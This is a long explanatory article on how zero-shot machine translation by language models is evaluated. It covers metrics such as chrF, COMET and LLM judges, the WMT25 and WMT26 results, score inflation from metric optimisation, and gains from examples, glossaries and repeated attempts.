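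An evaluator can retry when a reply is empty, incomplete or in the wrong language. If 70% of replies are usable, three attempts would raise this to 1 − 0.3³ = 97.3% if the attempts were independent, but they usually aren't. A model that refuses a text over copyright will often refuse it again, and at a temperature of zero the second reply should be the same as the first unless the evaluator changes the prompt. Retries should depend only on the form of the reply, because retrying whenever the quality score is low would amount to picking the best of several translations.

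Finally, the evaluator can give every failure a score of zero. This requires no repair, but the evaluator has to define failure. An empty reply clearly counts as one, but a good translation preceded by a polite line probably shouldn't.

### Translation ability or usable output?

Stripping rules, extractors, retries and WMT25's fallback all help to measure translation ability, because they are meant to keep other problems from affecting the score. Scoring the first reply unchanged, with zero for failures, measures how often the model produces something usable.

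Leaving out failed replies and scoring them as zero can rank models differently. Suppose model A averages 90 points on the 85% of texts for which it returns a translation, and model B averages 82 on 99%. If the evaluator leaves out the failures, A wins by 90 to 82. If failures count as zero, B wins by 81.2 to 76.5. Leaving out failures also raises the average of a model that refuses the hardest texts. Comparing the models only on texts that both translated avoids this, though those texts may be unusually easy.

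When an evaluation requires a strict output format, the score reflects both translation quality and the ability to follow the format. An evaluator who requires JSON only to make extraction easier may be penalising a model that translates well for a misplaced bracket. But sometimes the format is part of the job, and a broken file is a real failure for the user. WMT's plans for 2026 included documents in JSON, HTML or CSV, which systems would have to translate without making the file invalid.

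The same reply can also be fine for one user and useless for another. Someone reading a chat window can ignore "Here is the Czech version:", but a shop whose software copies replies straight into its website will publish that line. It is therefore worth reporting, for each model, both the quality of the translations the evaluator could recover and the share of first replies that were usable without repair.

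## What the metrics reward and what they miss

Even after an evaluator has extracted clean translations, the choice of metric can determine which model ranks first. For English to Egyptian Arabic at WMT25, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the median CometKiwi score among 37 systems but received the highest score when GPT-4.1 was the judge.

### What goes into each score

| Metric | What it takes in | What its developers fitted it to |
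|---|---|---|
| BLEU, chrF | Output and reference | Nothing, since it is a fixed formula |
| COMET, XCOMET, MetricX | Source, output and usually a reference | Human scores for earlier translations |
| CometKiwi | Source and output | Human scores for earlier translations |
| LLM judge | A prompt with the source, the output and usually the target language | General text and requests, with the scoring scale supplied in the prompt |

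BLEU and chrF penalize correct wording that differs from the reference, which is why "The famished larva hatched" scored so low in the caterpillar example. Trained metrics penalize it less because they compare vectors that represent meaning, and "famished" and "hungry" have similar vectors. A judge without a reference has no particular wording to compare the output with.

Text in the wrong language causes the opposite problem. CometKiwi's input doesn't include the name of the requested language, so a fluent Russian translation can score well when the prompt asked for Ukrainian. A reference gives COMET some indication of the language, but the underlying network produces similar vectors for sentences with the same meaning in any language. In the tests on African languages, TranslateGemma scored higher on a version of COMET when it apparently stopped writing in the requested language. The WMT25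 organisers named the requested language in their judging prompt to prevent this.

Overlap metrics give very low scores to output in the wrong script. Llama 3.1 8B scored 2.3 chrF++ for Bhojpuri at WMT25, so almost nothing in its output matched the reference. Bhojpuri is written in Devanagari, so the model may have replied in English, or it may have repeated itself at great length.

An overlap metric such as chrF gives an empty output zero. A learned metric such as COMET still gives it a score, which may not be the lowest possible, so evaluators need a separate rule for empty outputs. Repetition is harder to handle. A perfect translation printed 50 times scores only 9 out of 100 on chrF, but common versions of COMET cut off text after 512 tokens, so most of a long repetition may not affect the score.

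Mistakes in the source text can also distort metric scores. The WMT25 prompt included an instruction to fix errors in the speech transcripts, but Kocmi and colleagues warn that a correct translation may score lower if it departs from a faulty transcript.

Trained metrics have few human scores to train on for low-resource languages, and LLM judges may also be weak in these languages. Command A officially supports 23 languages, but the organisers used it to score 30 language pairs because its scores agreed well with those of the other metrics. Agreement among metrics is weak evidence of accuracy, since they could all make the same mistakes.

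### How WMT25 combined five metrics

For most language pairs, the automatic ranking used two LLM judges (GPT-4.1 and Command A), two trained metrics that use the reference (MetricX-24 and XCOMET) and one that doesn't (CometKiwi). The organisers hoped the different types would offset one another's weaknesses. For example, a poor reference misleads only the metrics that use it.

The five metrics have different scales, so the organisers converted each system's average score x on a metric to

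z = (x − median) / (best score − 25th percentile)

Starting the range at the 25th percentile keeps a few very poor systems from shrinking the differences between the good ones. The organisers then averaged the five z values with equal weight and converted the averages to the final scale, on which 1 is best.

Applying the formula to the published scores for Egyptian Arabic shows how Tencent's Shy-hunyuan-MT beat Gemini 2.5 Pro. Higher is better in every column.

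| Metric | Shy-hunyuan-MT | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Shy-hunyuan-MT, z | Gemini, z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi | 0.658 | 0.552 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| MetricX-24 | −5.7 | −7.6 | 0.67 | 0.21 |
| XCOMET | 0.388 | 0.267 | 0.84 | 0.12 |
| Command A as judge | 76.3 | 79.5 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 75.0 | 84.5 | 0.38 | 0.72 |
| Average | | | 0.62 | 0.32 |

Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first and Gemini eighth, but they would have swapped places if only the two judges' scores had counted. The three trained metrics made up 60% of the weight, and their scores outweighed the judges'.

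The pattern was similar but weaker for Czech, where Shy-hunyuan-MT came first and Gemini second. Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first on all three trained metrics but third with each judge. It led the automatic ranking for every language pair except Bhojpuri, where it came 21st of 35 and Gemini came first. The choice of metric can't fully explain that low position, because the organisers used only chrF++ for both Bhojpuri and Maasai, and Shy-hunyuan-MT led for Maasai.

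Kocmi and colleagues report that human annotators mostly agreed with the judges about Gemini, which beat the other models in 14 language pairs. Shy-hunyuan-MT finished well below the top but was strong for its size. It has only 7 billion parameters, and it reached the top group in its category, smaller open models, in 10 pairs.

### How optimising for a metric inflates it

Kocmi and colleagues had warned of this result when they published the automatic ranking. Some developers had optimised their systems for the metrics used in the ranking. Developers can do this by rewarding high-scoring outputs during training, or by generating several translations after training and keeping the one with the highest score. Some teams used the organisers' judging method, GEMBA-ESA, as a reward in training.

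Using a metric to choose among translations inflates the score on that metric. Suppose a model writes eight translations of each sentence and a program keeps the one that scores highest. Suppose also that the true quality of the eight has a standard deviation of 3 points and the metric's errors have a standard deviation of 4. If the two are independent and normally distributed, the scores have a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5.

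The highest of eight such scores is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, so selection raises the score by 7.1 points. Only 3²/5², or 36%, of that gain, about 2.6 points, reflects better translations. The rest comes from picking sentences that the metric scored too high.

Scoring the selected translations with a second metric would reveal this only if the two metrics made different errors. If the second metric is equally accurate and its errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the first metric's, its score rises by 4.8 points, still almost twice the real improvement. Trained metrics often learn from the same human scores, so their errors are probably correlated. Averaging three of them therefore offers less protection than averaging three metrics with independent errors.

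The Czech results for Laniqo, another WMT25 entry, look like an example of this. It came second on XCOMET and fifth on CometKiwi, but both judges scored it below nearly 30 other systems. The combined ranking put it level with Command A. When Zouhar and colleagues had professional translators score ten of the WMT25 translations into Japanese, Laniqo came last in every version of the experiment. Japanese results are only indirect evidence about Czech, but they suggest that the judges were more accurate than the two metrics.

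The same thing had happened at WMT a year earlier, when Unbabel's Tower-70B led every automatic ranking but not every human ranking (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024, *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*).

LLM judges are open to the same problem. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* describes a University of Amsterdam system that used a judge to compare two candidate translations and pick the better one. This selection can give users better translations, but anyone who then scores the system with a similar judge will overstate the improvement. Independent evaluators often can't tell which metrics a developer used, so they can't be sure of avoiding them.

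Optimisation may not explain all of Shy-hunyuan-MT's lead in Egyptian Arabic. CometKiwi ranked Gemini 18th for Egyptian Arabic but ninth for Czech. One possible reason is that Gemini wrote in the Egyptian dialect, as requested, and CometKiwi had more Standard Arabic in its training data. CometKiwi's input doesn't indicate which one the user wanted.

### When human translations lose

Human references reached the top group in only six of 15 language pairs at WMT25, so some outputs lost points on reference-based metrics for differing from a reference that people liked less.

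A higher score doesn't necessarily mean that the machines translated better than professionals. In the Japanese experiment by Zouhar and colleagues, the human translation came fifth of ten when annotators saw one translation at a time, 4.9 points behind Gemini. When they saw three at once, it came third, 1.9 points behind. Comparing translations may have helped them notice errors in fluent machine output. Individual scores were noisy in both versions. Two annotators scoring the same translation differed by an average of 20 points in the first version and 17 in the second.

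In *Beyond Prompts*, Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026) tested how many errors WMT's annotators find. Three professional linguists independently marked errors in 600 English–Russian translations from WMT24 and WMT25. The researchers used the annotations of two linguists as the standard for judging the third linguist, WMT's annotators and several automatic methods.

| Annotator or method | Share of the standard's errors found | Share of marked errors that match the standard | Better translation identified |
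|---|---|---|---|
| Third linguist | 46.8% | 44.3% | 75.3% |
| WMT annotators | 12.3% | 61.9% | 42.7% |
| GEMBA-ESA with GPT-5.4 | 24.9% | 41.3% | 57.3% |
| XCOMET-XXL | 18.3% | 36.4% | 58.3% |
| ORBIT-MC | 60.3% | 45.8% | 69.3% |

ORBIT-MC, the researchers' own method, combines the error lists from three language models. It found more of the errors than the third linguist did but was worse at identifying the better translation.

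WMT's annotators missed most of the errors, but the ones they marked were usually real. Their low figure in the last column probably reflects ties, since an annotator who marks nothing in either translation hasn't picked a winner. WMT ranks systems by the annotators' 0-to-100 scores, not by the errors they mark, so its rankings may be better than this table implies. The researchers also chose difficult material in a single language pair. Still, rankings based on such annotations may favour fluent translations with errors that only a careful reader would notice.

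### Judges that disagree

The two WMT25 judges, Command A and GPT-4.1, scored the same translations with the same prompt but often disagreed on Egyptian Arabic. Command A ranked the competition entry Algharb first, with 80.0 points, while GPT-4.1 ranked it eighth, with 73.9. GPT-4.1 ranked its own translations second, with 84.1, while Command A ranked them fourth, with 78.4.

GPT-4.1 scored Gemini, Claude 4 and Command A higher than Command A did, so its scores aren't clear evidence that it prefers its own output. Command A ranked its own translations eighth, lower than GPT-4.1 ranked them. For Czech, GPT-4.1 scored every leading system, including Algharb, higher than Command A did, so the disagreement over Algharb seems specific to Arabic. These differences also mean that an 80 from one judge isn't equivalent to an 80 from the other.

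*Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro, 2026) also varied the judging prompt. The study tested nine kinds of prompt on four open models, which gave scores from 1 to 5 to translations, summaries and other texts in 27 languages. Most of the texts were human-written references, so the differences in scores mainly reflected the judge and the prompt.

When the judging instructions were in the language of the text instead of English, Google's Gemma 3 gave scores 0.83 points higher on average, and Cohere's Aya Expanse gave scores 0.32 points lower. Aya's scores for Yoruba fell by 2.16 points, more than half of the scale. Averaging the judges' scores would hide most of this because the changes partly cancel out.

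The researchers also ranked the prompts by the scores they produced and compared these rankings across judges. The average correlation between two judges' rankings was 0.46 for translation in high-resource languages and 0.04 for low-resource languages. In low-resource languages, then, knowing which prompts led one judge to give higher scores was almost no help in predicting which would do so for another.

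On a set of real translations involving African languages, the judging models' scores had correlations of 0.22 to 0.46 with human scores. Gemma had its highest correlation, and Aya its lowest, when the instructions were in the language of the translation. The main experiment included none of the leading commercial models, which may be more reliable, but its results give evaluators a good reason to test a judging prompt with the model and languages they plan to use.

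A prompt that is good for diagnosing errors may be a poor choice for ranking models. Popov and colleagues used GPT-5.2 as the judge and found that it caught 30.9% of the errors linguists had marked when given a detailed prompt with examples of errors, compared with 20.8% when given the GEMBA-ESA prompt. But with the detailed prompt, it identified the better translation less often, 56.7% of the time compared with 60.7%.

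Model judges have the advantage of consistency. Tencent had ten professional annotators score 651 Chinese–English translations and ran TransRubric ten times on the same texts. According to *Hy-MT3*, the ten scores for a translation had an average standard deviation of 15.6 points for the humans and 3.3 for TransRubric. But this compares ten different people with ten runs of the same two models. Ten different judging models would probably disagree more, and a judge can be consistent and still be biased.

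Tencent also compared each annotator's preferences between translations with a standard based on expert revisions of the annotators' scores. TransRubric agreed with the standard 59.9% of the time, compared with 54.7% for the average annotator, although three of the ten annotators agreed with it more often than TransRubric did.

### Human evaluation at WMT26

After automatic and human results did not match in 2025, WMT decided not to publish an automatic ranking before the 2026 human evaluation. It planned to have people score every entry this time, except obviously broken ones, and to show them several translations side by side.

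Scoring every system equally would have been expensive, so the plan was to sample weaker systems less and less as results came in. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2026), three of whose authors also helped organise WMT26, describes several ways to do this. In one, annotators first score a few texts from every system. A program then repeatedly chooses which system to score next, picking each with probability inversely proportional to its current rank. With 40 systems, the leader would get about 23% of the later judgments and the last system about 0.6%, compared with 2.5% each under equal sampling.

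A system could look worse simply because annotators scored its translations of more difficult texts. To correct for this, the researchers model each score as the sum of the system's quality, the difficulty of the text and random error. They then estimate the missing scores and compare all systems on the same texts.

LLM Reference's *Best LLM for translation* (2026), a page on a site that tracks language models, lists average ranks from the WMT26 human evaluation. Lower is better:

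| Model | Average rank across language pairs |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.8 |
| Qwen-MT-Lumen | 6.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 22.0 |
| Command A+ | 26.0 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 29.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.1 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 35.1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 39.8 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 41.5 |

A Gemini model again did very well. The specialised entry Qwen-MT-Lumen, submitted in a 14-billion-parameter version, also ranked ahead of GPT-5.5. *Qwen-MT-Lumen at WMT2026* (2026) had evaluated it with an LLM judge before the human results came out. So a specialised system that does well with automatic judges can also do well with human ones.

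Average ranks don't show how much better one model is than another. They also depend on which other systems competed in each language pair. LLM Reference names Command A+ the best choice for translation, although five models in the table have better ranks. Its rules exclude those five from the top spot for reasons such as preview status.

### References made from machine translation

WMT26 also changed its references. WMT said the references for its quality-evaluation task would be machine translations that people had edited or that a program had selected and reviewed. Some language pairs would have no reference.

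A reference made by editing a machine translation is cheaper than one translated from scratch, but it tends to keep the wording of the system that produced the draft. If that system wrote "The famished larva hatched." and an editor accepted it as the reference, the system's output scores 100 on chrF, while the more accurate "The very hungry caterpillar hatched." scores only 34.7. Other systems that choose similar words also score higher.

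Selecting references automatically can build a metric's preferences into them. *In the Blind* (2026) describes a project that built references by picking among the outputs of several models. In one version, TranslateGemma and Tencent's HY-MT were the two most frequently chosen systems in 13 of 16 language pairs. Google trained TranslateGemma with automatic metrics as the reward, so its output may have an advantage when metrics are used to choose references. Other models would then get higher scores on a reference-based metric for resembling TranslateGemma's output.

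Without references, evaluators depend more on LLM judges, which may be biased. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes an LLM judge that ranked edited machine translations 1.3 on average and human translations written from scratch 13.3. The edited versions may have been more polished, or the judge may have favoured translations that stay close to the structure of the source and penalised a human translator's freer choices.

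The quality-evaluation task measured how closely different metrics followed the WMT26 human scores, and *Hy-MT3* reproduces the results for eight language pairs. The segment column measures how well a metric tracks the differences between translations of the same text. The system column measures how well the metric's comparisons between systems match human ones, taking into account how clear the difference is. A perfect metric would score 1 on both.

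| Metric | Segments | Systems |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash as judge | 0.736 | 0.924 |
| COMET-22 | 0.610 | 0.862 |
| chrF | 0.601 | 0.890 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 0.540 | 0.822 |
| Llama 3.3 70B as judge | 0.510 | 0.884 |
| CometKiwi-22 | 0.426 | 0.724 |

The best judges clearly lead, but chrF, a formula from 2015, ranked systems better than all three COMET models. Developers rarely optimise for chrF, so its scores may have been less inflated. The edited references may also have helped it. The judge based on Llama 3.3 did worse than chrF in both columns, although Tencent writes that all the LLM-based methods clearly beat conventional metrics.

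When decent reference translations are available, these results support scoring zero-shot translations with a strong, recent judge model from a company whose models aren't in the comparison, and using chrF as a second check that takes little compute. If the two disagree about the winner, people should read the translations.

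## What examples, instructions and extra computation add

A zero-shot test leaves out most of the help a human translator would expect. The model gets no earlier translations, glossary or style guide, and usually only one attempt. Adding these aids one at a time shows how far a model's zero-shot score is from what it can do. In published experiments, the effects range from a clear loss to a gain of more than 35 points.

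The size of this gap affects what a zero-shot score means. People read the score as a lower bound on the model's ability, as a measure of its default behaviour, or as a forecast of how well it will translate in use. The score can be a good guide to one of these and a poor guide to another, because a model may translate badly by default and very well with five examples.

### Examples that show the format

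In 2023, Rachel Bawden and François Yvon tested BLOOM, an open base model covering 46 languages. Without examples, BLOOM often kept writing after the translation or answered in the wrong language. A few examples in the prompt largely fixed both problems, and the translations became very good for several language pairs. As with GPT-4o and Filipino, the examples mostly showed the model what kind of text to produce and where to stop.

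The same year, David Vilar and colleagues at Google compared ways of choosing example translations for PaLM. They concluded that the quality of the examples mattered most, more than their similarity to the text to be translated. Even with good examples, PaLM performed worse than the best conventional systems of the time.

Instruction-tuned models have less need of a demonstration, but some still benefit. Arcan ran his three small models with no examples and with five, which he took from a separate part of FLORES. He chose them either at random or by how similar their English side was to the source sentence. These are the average BLEU scores for translation from English into five Romance languages:

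| Model | No examples | Five random examples | Five similar examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 29.0 | 28.3 | 28.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 28.6 | 31.1 | 31.3 |
| Mistral | 19.0 | 29.2 | 30.0 |

Llama goes from first place to last, and Mistral overtakes it after trailing by ten points.

Most of Mistral's gain again seems to come from producing less extra text, since random examples raised BLEU by 10.2 points but chrF++ by only 3.9, and they worked almost as well as similar examples. Romanian, Qwen's weakest language, is a partial exception, because similar examples beat random ones there by about 1.5 BLEU for both Mistral and Qwen. The content of the examples probably helped too in that case.

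Llama's replies were apparently clean without examples, so the examples had little to fix. Its drop was small, and its COMET score hardly changed. Arcan suggests that small models may be more sensitive to long prompts. Examples can do much more damage in an unfamiliar template, as TranslateGemma's collapse in AfriScience-MT probably shows.

### Examples that teach the language

Examples can also supply words and grammar that the model lacks. *An Empirical Study of Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Machine Translation* (Lu, Jhajj and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ten languages with very little training text, including Efik and Oro from Nigeria, Ladin from the Italian Alps, and Quechua. The study put up to 1,000 example translations before each sentence to be translated.

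With 1,000 examples, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored between 3.7 and 35.6 chrF++ points higher than with none, depending on the language. The researchers also compared random examples with ones retrieved by BM25, a standard search formula that looks for shared words and gives rare words more weight. It searched the English side of the examples for sentences like the one to be translated. The averages over the ten languages, translating from English, were:

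| Examples in the prompt | Random | Retrieved |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 34.4 | 36.7 |
| 50 | 37.5 | 40.3 |
| 250 | 40.2 | 41.2 |
| 1,000 | 41.7 | 41.8 |

Going from 5 to 1,000 random examples doubles the number between seven and eight times, and each doubling added nearly one point. The format should be clear after the first few examples, so most of this improvement must come from the content of the sentences. The gain over this range was largest for languages the model translated poorly at first. Oro rose from 23.3 to 42.9, while Mauritian Creole, which is close to French, rose only from 58.3 to 60.8.

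Other results from the same study support this explanation. Translation into English improved much less, as you would expect if the models' main difficulty was writing the low-resource language. The subject of the examples also mattered. For the seven languages with a usable Bible translation, the researchers tried replacing the Wikipedia sentences with Bible verses. Adding more verses soon stopped helping and sometimes lowered the score, whereas adding more Wikipedia sentences kept raising it. Sorting the examples by length made no clear difference.

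Tamazight, a Berber language, gained the most from its first example. The test uses the Tifinagh script, but people also write Tamazight in Latin and Arabic letters. I suspect the first example mostly indicated which script to use, and the later ones supplied vocabulary.

Fifty retrieved examples worked as well as 250 random ones. Using fifty saves computation but doesn't save translators any work, because the program picks them from a pool of about 1,000 translated sentences.

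That pool also exposes an oddity in the zero-shot label. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 27B on all 1,012 sentences in the pool for English to Efik, and compared it with the original model:

| Model | No examples | 5 retrieved | 25 retrieved | 250 retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 19.8 | 25.5 | 28.4 | 29.3 |
| Fine-tuned Gemma | 27.3 | 28.5 | 29.3 | 30.1 |

Only the fine-tuned model's 27.3 is a zero-shot score, although both scores depend on the same translated sentences. The fine-tuned model was trained on them, while the original model scored 28.4 with some of them in its prompt.

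More examples did not always help. Gemma and Llama 3.3 70B sometimes failed when given 500 or 1,000 examples, partly because the prompt became too long for them. The experiments cost more than $30,000 in commercial model fees, so few communities that speak these languages could afford to repeat them.

### Adding a dictionary

Professional translators often work with a list of approved terms. A model given such a list should score higher, but that may be because the list helps it translate or only because the list reveals some of the words in the reference translation.

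Semenov, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Terminology Translation Task*, describe a test that separates the two. Each system translated the same texts with no dictionary, with a proper dictionary of technical terms, and with a dictionary of random words from the text. For one sentence of software documentation, the proper dictionary gave "Verbrauchsmodell" for "consumption model", while the random one gave the German words used in the reference translation for "include" and "want". A translator would hardly need help with these, but using the same forms as the reference raises the overlap score.

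An entry based on OpenAI's o3 translated single sentences from English into German, Russian and Spanish. It averaged 63.6 chrF++ with no dictionary, 68.1 with a dictionary of random words and 71.0 with a dictionary of proper terms. Random words alone raised the score by 4.5 points, about 60% of the 7.4-point gain from proper terms.

The other part of the task used annual reports from Hong Kong's monetary authority, translated between English and Chinese. Each document came with a dictionary of up to 1,000 entries. The organisers also had GPT-5 mark errors and added up penalties for them, so lower scores are better in the last three columns.

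| System | chrF++, none | chrF++, random | chrF++, proper | Penalty, none | Penalty, random | Penalty, proper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erlendur | 57.4 | 57.9 | 60.2 | 33.1 | 35.0 | 29.2 |
| CommandA-WMT | 54.9 | 56.7 | 59.6 | 56.0 | 56.1 | 37.7 |
| MeGuMa | 51.0 | 48.4 | 54.3 | 116.0 | 186.5 | 85.1 |
| STITCH | 47.5 | 49.9 | 53.4 | 90.4 | 74.4 | 57.2 |

Cohere's CommandA-WMT shows the difference between random words and proper terms most clearly. Random words raised its chrF++ by 1.8 points but left the penalty from the judge, GPT-5, unchanged, so they probably just brought its wording closer to the reference. Proper terms cut the penalty by a third, though some of that cut may be because GPT-5 also received the list of terms and could check the translation against it. Random words made MeGuMa worse on both measures and STITCH better on both, so their effect depends on how a system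 uses them.

Weak models may have trouble using a long dictionary. The organisers' baseline, OpenAI's small GPT-4.1-nano, used the right term 90.7% of the time when it translated single sentences with one or two dictionary entries. On the financial documents, this fell to 54.7%, and the proper dictionary raised its chrF++ only from 46.1 to 47.9. The language pair and subject also changed, so the dictionary's length isn't the only possible cause. The programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists the next year's findings under the subtitle "The Hard Part is Finding the Terms, Not Using Them", which fits the explanation that long dictionaries are harder to use.

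### Translating to order

For 2026, WMT planned to make such requirements part of the test by attaching instructions to each text. An instruction could call for a style that conflicts with the source, such as a formal version of a post full of slang. Another could require the system to keep features that a translator might tidy up, such as "yuhuuuuuu" or "WHAT?!?!".

A model can translate the meaning well while ignoring the user's instructions. In *Qwen-MT-Lumen at WMT2026*, Alibaba's team had an LLM judge rate each output from 1 to 5, once for following the instructions and once for translation quality. A 4 or 5 counted as a pass.

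| Model | Followed instructions | Good translation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max, with reasoning | 83.8% | 94.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.7% | 91.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.4% | 94.0% |
| Qwen-MT-Lumen | 83.4% | 92.0% |
| Qwen3.7-Max, without reasoning | 78.4% | 85.3% |

GPT-5.5 would pass on 94% of the outputs if they were tested for quality alone. Between 77.4% and 83.4% of the outputs passed on both counts, and the lower figure applies if no output failed both.

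Lumen's failures were concentrated in four language pairs. Its pass rate for instructions was 60.6% from English into Russian, 64.0% into Czech, 68.4% into Estonian and 81.9% into German, but above 95% for nearly every other pair. It translated those four pairs as well as the others. The most likely reason is that their instructions were harder, or that more of their texts had a real instruction. The overall pass rate of 83.4% also seems to give these pairs extra weight, since an equal average over all the pairs would be well above that.

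These numbers come from Alibaba, which competes with the developers of GPT-5.5 and Gemini. Alibaba also used the judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to supply the reward when training Lumen, so Lumen's scores may be too high. This matters less for the gap between the instruction and quality scores of GPT-5.5 and Gemini, which Alibaba did not train.

Software around the model can also account for some of the score. When Lumen receives a JSON or HTML file, a program extracts the text, has the model translate it, and puts the translations back in place. The model therefore cannot misplace a bracket. A user who sends the same file straight to the model would get a less reliable result.

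### A second attempt

The simplest way to use more computation is to ask the model to translate the text again. In *Ladders in Chaos*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) had models translate a text and then sent the message "Please translate again for a better version" up to 30 times. They tested GPT-4o-mini and two Qwen3 models on translation from English into six languages.

The second version of the translation was better than the first in every language and on every metric. Qwen3 32B gained about 1.5 COMET points when translating into Russian. Human annotators who compared its first two translations also preferred the second for accuracy, fluency and style. After about five rounds, scores levelled off, and in some languages they fell.

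Wu and colleagues think that part of the gain from a second attempt comes from having the whole first translation in the prompt, rather than from the model detecting its own mistakes. A model writes from beginning to end, so it translates the first sentence before it has produced the rest. On the second attempt, it can produce an opening that fits what comes later. Wu and colleagues also found that showing the model only its latest version worked better than showing it all the earlier ones.

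An evaluator can also generate many translations and use a metric to pick one. Wu and colleagues compared picking from 30 successive rewrites with picking from 30 independent translations. Annotators found the rewrites more fluent and better in style, but the independent translations more accurate. Perhaps a model drifts from the source as it keeps rewriting its own text.

A similar method seemed to help a smaller model at WMT25. In *IRB-MT at WMT25 Translation Task*, Grubišić and Korenčić (2025) had Gemma 3 12B translate each paragraph, reason in roughly 300 words about possible improvements, and write a final version. In the automatic ranking, this system placed above the organisers' plain zero-shot run of the same model in 29 of 31 language pairs, with a median improvement of 1.8 points.

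That comparison probably overstates what refinement added. Grubišić and Korenčić always translated one paragraph at a time, while the organisers' script tried whole documents first, which small models often handled badly. In their own comparison using the metric MetricX, their system scored similarly to basic Gemma or slightly better for most language pairs. The large gains in some languages, such as 6.4 for Ukrainian, may therefore come mostly from translating shorter texts.

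The University of Amsterdam went much further at WMT26. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* describes how Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 each wrote eight successive versions of every text. Gemini then compared the versions in pairs, judging each pair twice, in opposite orders, because a judge may favour whichever translation comes first. A version's score was its wins minus its losses, and the best version from each model went on to a final comparison. This took 16 translations and 142 judgments for each text, compared with one translation in a plain zero-shot test.

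The team tested the judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, on sets of eight WMT25 translations that people had already scored. It picked the best translation 20.2% of the time for English to Chinese and 36.0% for English to Russian, compared with 12.5% for random choice. For Chinese, the best conventional metric did so no more than 18.2% of the time. The task may have been harder in the submission, because eight versions from one model are likely to be more alike than translations from eight different systems.

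The team did not publish a comparison between its finished system and a single zero-shot translation from Gemini or GPT-5.4. The closest evidence is the earlier experiment with GPT-4o-mini, in which producing successive versions and then selecting among them clearly beat a single attempt. These results don't show how much of the benefit remains when the first translation comes from a much stronger model.

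Reasoning before the first attempt helps less consistently. *Unlocking Reasoning Capability on Machine Translation in Large Language Models* (2026) compares four models (Claude 4 Opus, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Cohere's Command A Reasoning) with and without reasoning on nine language pairs. As measured by XCOMET, reasoning improved translation in only one of the 36 combinations of model and language pair, Claude's translations into Farsi. In Alibaba's WMT26 results, however, reasoning raised Qwen3.7-Max's pass rate by 8.7 points for quality and 5.4 for instructions.

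The newer model may reason more usefully, or reasoning may help more when a text comes with requirements to meet. The measures also differ. XCOMET doesn't take the instructions as input, and an LLM judge may give higher scores for changes that XCOMET doesn't detect. Running Qwen3.7-Max on the older test with both measures would help distinguish between these explanations.

### Is it a lower bound?

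If ability means the best translation a model can produce with any kind of help, a zero-shot score is almost by definition a lower bound on that ability, because giving no help is one of the options. But contamination, or a metric that the developer has optimised for, can push the score above the model's real ability.

A model can score lower with help, such as examples or a dictionary, than it does zero-shot. Five examples made Llama 3.2 slightly worse, and a dictionary of random words made MeGuMa much worse. Someone who adds a glossary or examples has to check that they help.

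Lower bounds also can't rank models. Knowing that Llama can reach at least 29 BLEU and Mistral at least 19 doesn't show which can reach more, and five examples were enough to put Mistral ahead. The bound can be close to what a model can reach or far below it. Qwen2.5 14B gained only half a chrF++ point in French from five random examples, while Gemini gained nearly 20 in Oro just by going from 5 examples to 1,000.

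### Is it the default behaviour?

A zero-shot score comes closest to measuring default behaviour when the evaluator sends an ordinary request, keeps the model's default settings and scores the first reply unedited. Most tests instead add an instruction to output only the translation, set the temperature to zero and clean up the reply, so their scores reflect more orderly output than people get in normal use.

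A model's default setting can also be ambiguous. Qwen3.7-Max passed on quality 94.0% of the time with reasoning and 85.3% without it, and both are zero-shot results. A company may turn reasoning on in its chatbot and off in the service it sells to developers, so a score should be reported with the reasoning setting used. The idea of a default hardly applies to a base model like BLOOM, since anyone who used it seriously would have put examples in the prompt.

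### Is it a forecast?

A zero-shot score on similar texts is a reasonable forecast of the translation quality someone will get by pasting an email into a chatbot, because the user supplies about as much information as the evaluator did. It is a poor forecast for a translation agency, which usually has a glossary and thousands of earlier translations, and software that can add the relevant ones to every prompt. The agency should test models with that material included, since the scores and the ranking may change. It should also have people or a judge check the results, because a glossary taken from old translations can raise an overlap score without improving the text much.

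Zero-shot scores predict a model's performance with examples least well for low-resource languages. With a thousand translated sentences in the prompt, Oro speakers could expect Gemini 2.5 Flash to score about 43 chrF++, but from its zero-shot score alone they could easily conclude that it was useless to them. They would have to read the output to judge whether translations at that level were good enough to use.

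## Whether a difference between two models is real

A model that scores slightly higher than another may translate better, or the test texts and the prompt may have suited it. The size of the gap also depends on how hard the texts are, and poor reference translations can give the worse model the higher score.

### Easy texts hide differences

If two models translate a sentence perfectly, that sentence can't show which model is better. By 2024 this had become a problem at WMT. *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* (Proietti et al., 2025) reports that the best system for each language that year almost always received a human score between 90 and 100 out of 100. For English to Spanish, the top systems made hardly any errors.

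Paying annotators to score easy segments can slightly weaken the evidence that two models differ, as an invented example shows. Suppose a test has 500 segments, and model A beats model B by an average of 5 points on the hardest 100 but only equals it on the other 400. The average gap on the whole test is then 1 point. If the segment-by-segment differences have a standard deviation of 15 points on the hard segments and 3 on the easy ones, the gap is about 3.0 times its standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an average) on the whole test, and 3.3 times on the 100 hard segments alone.

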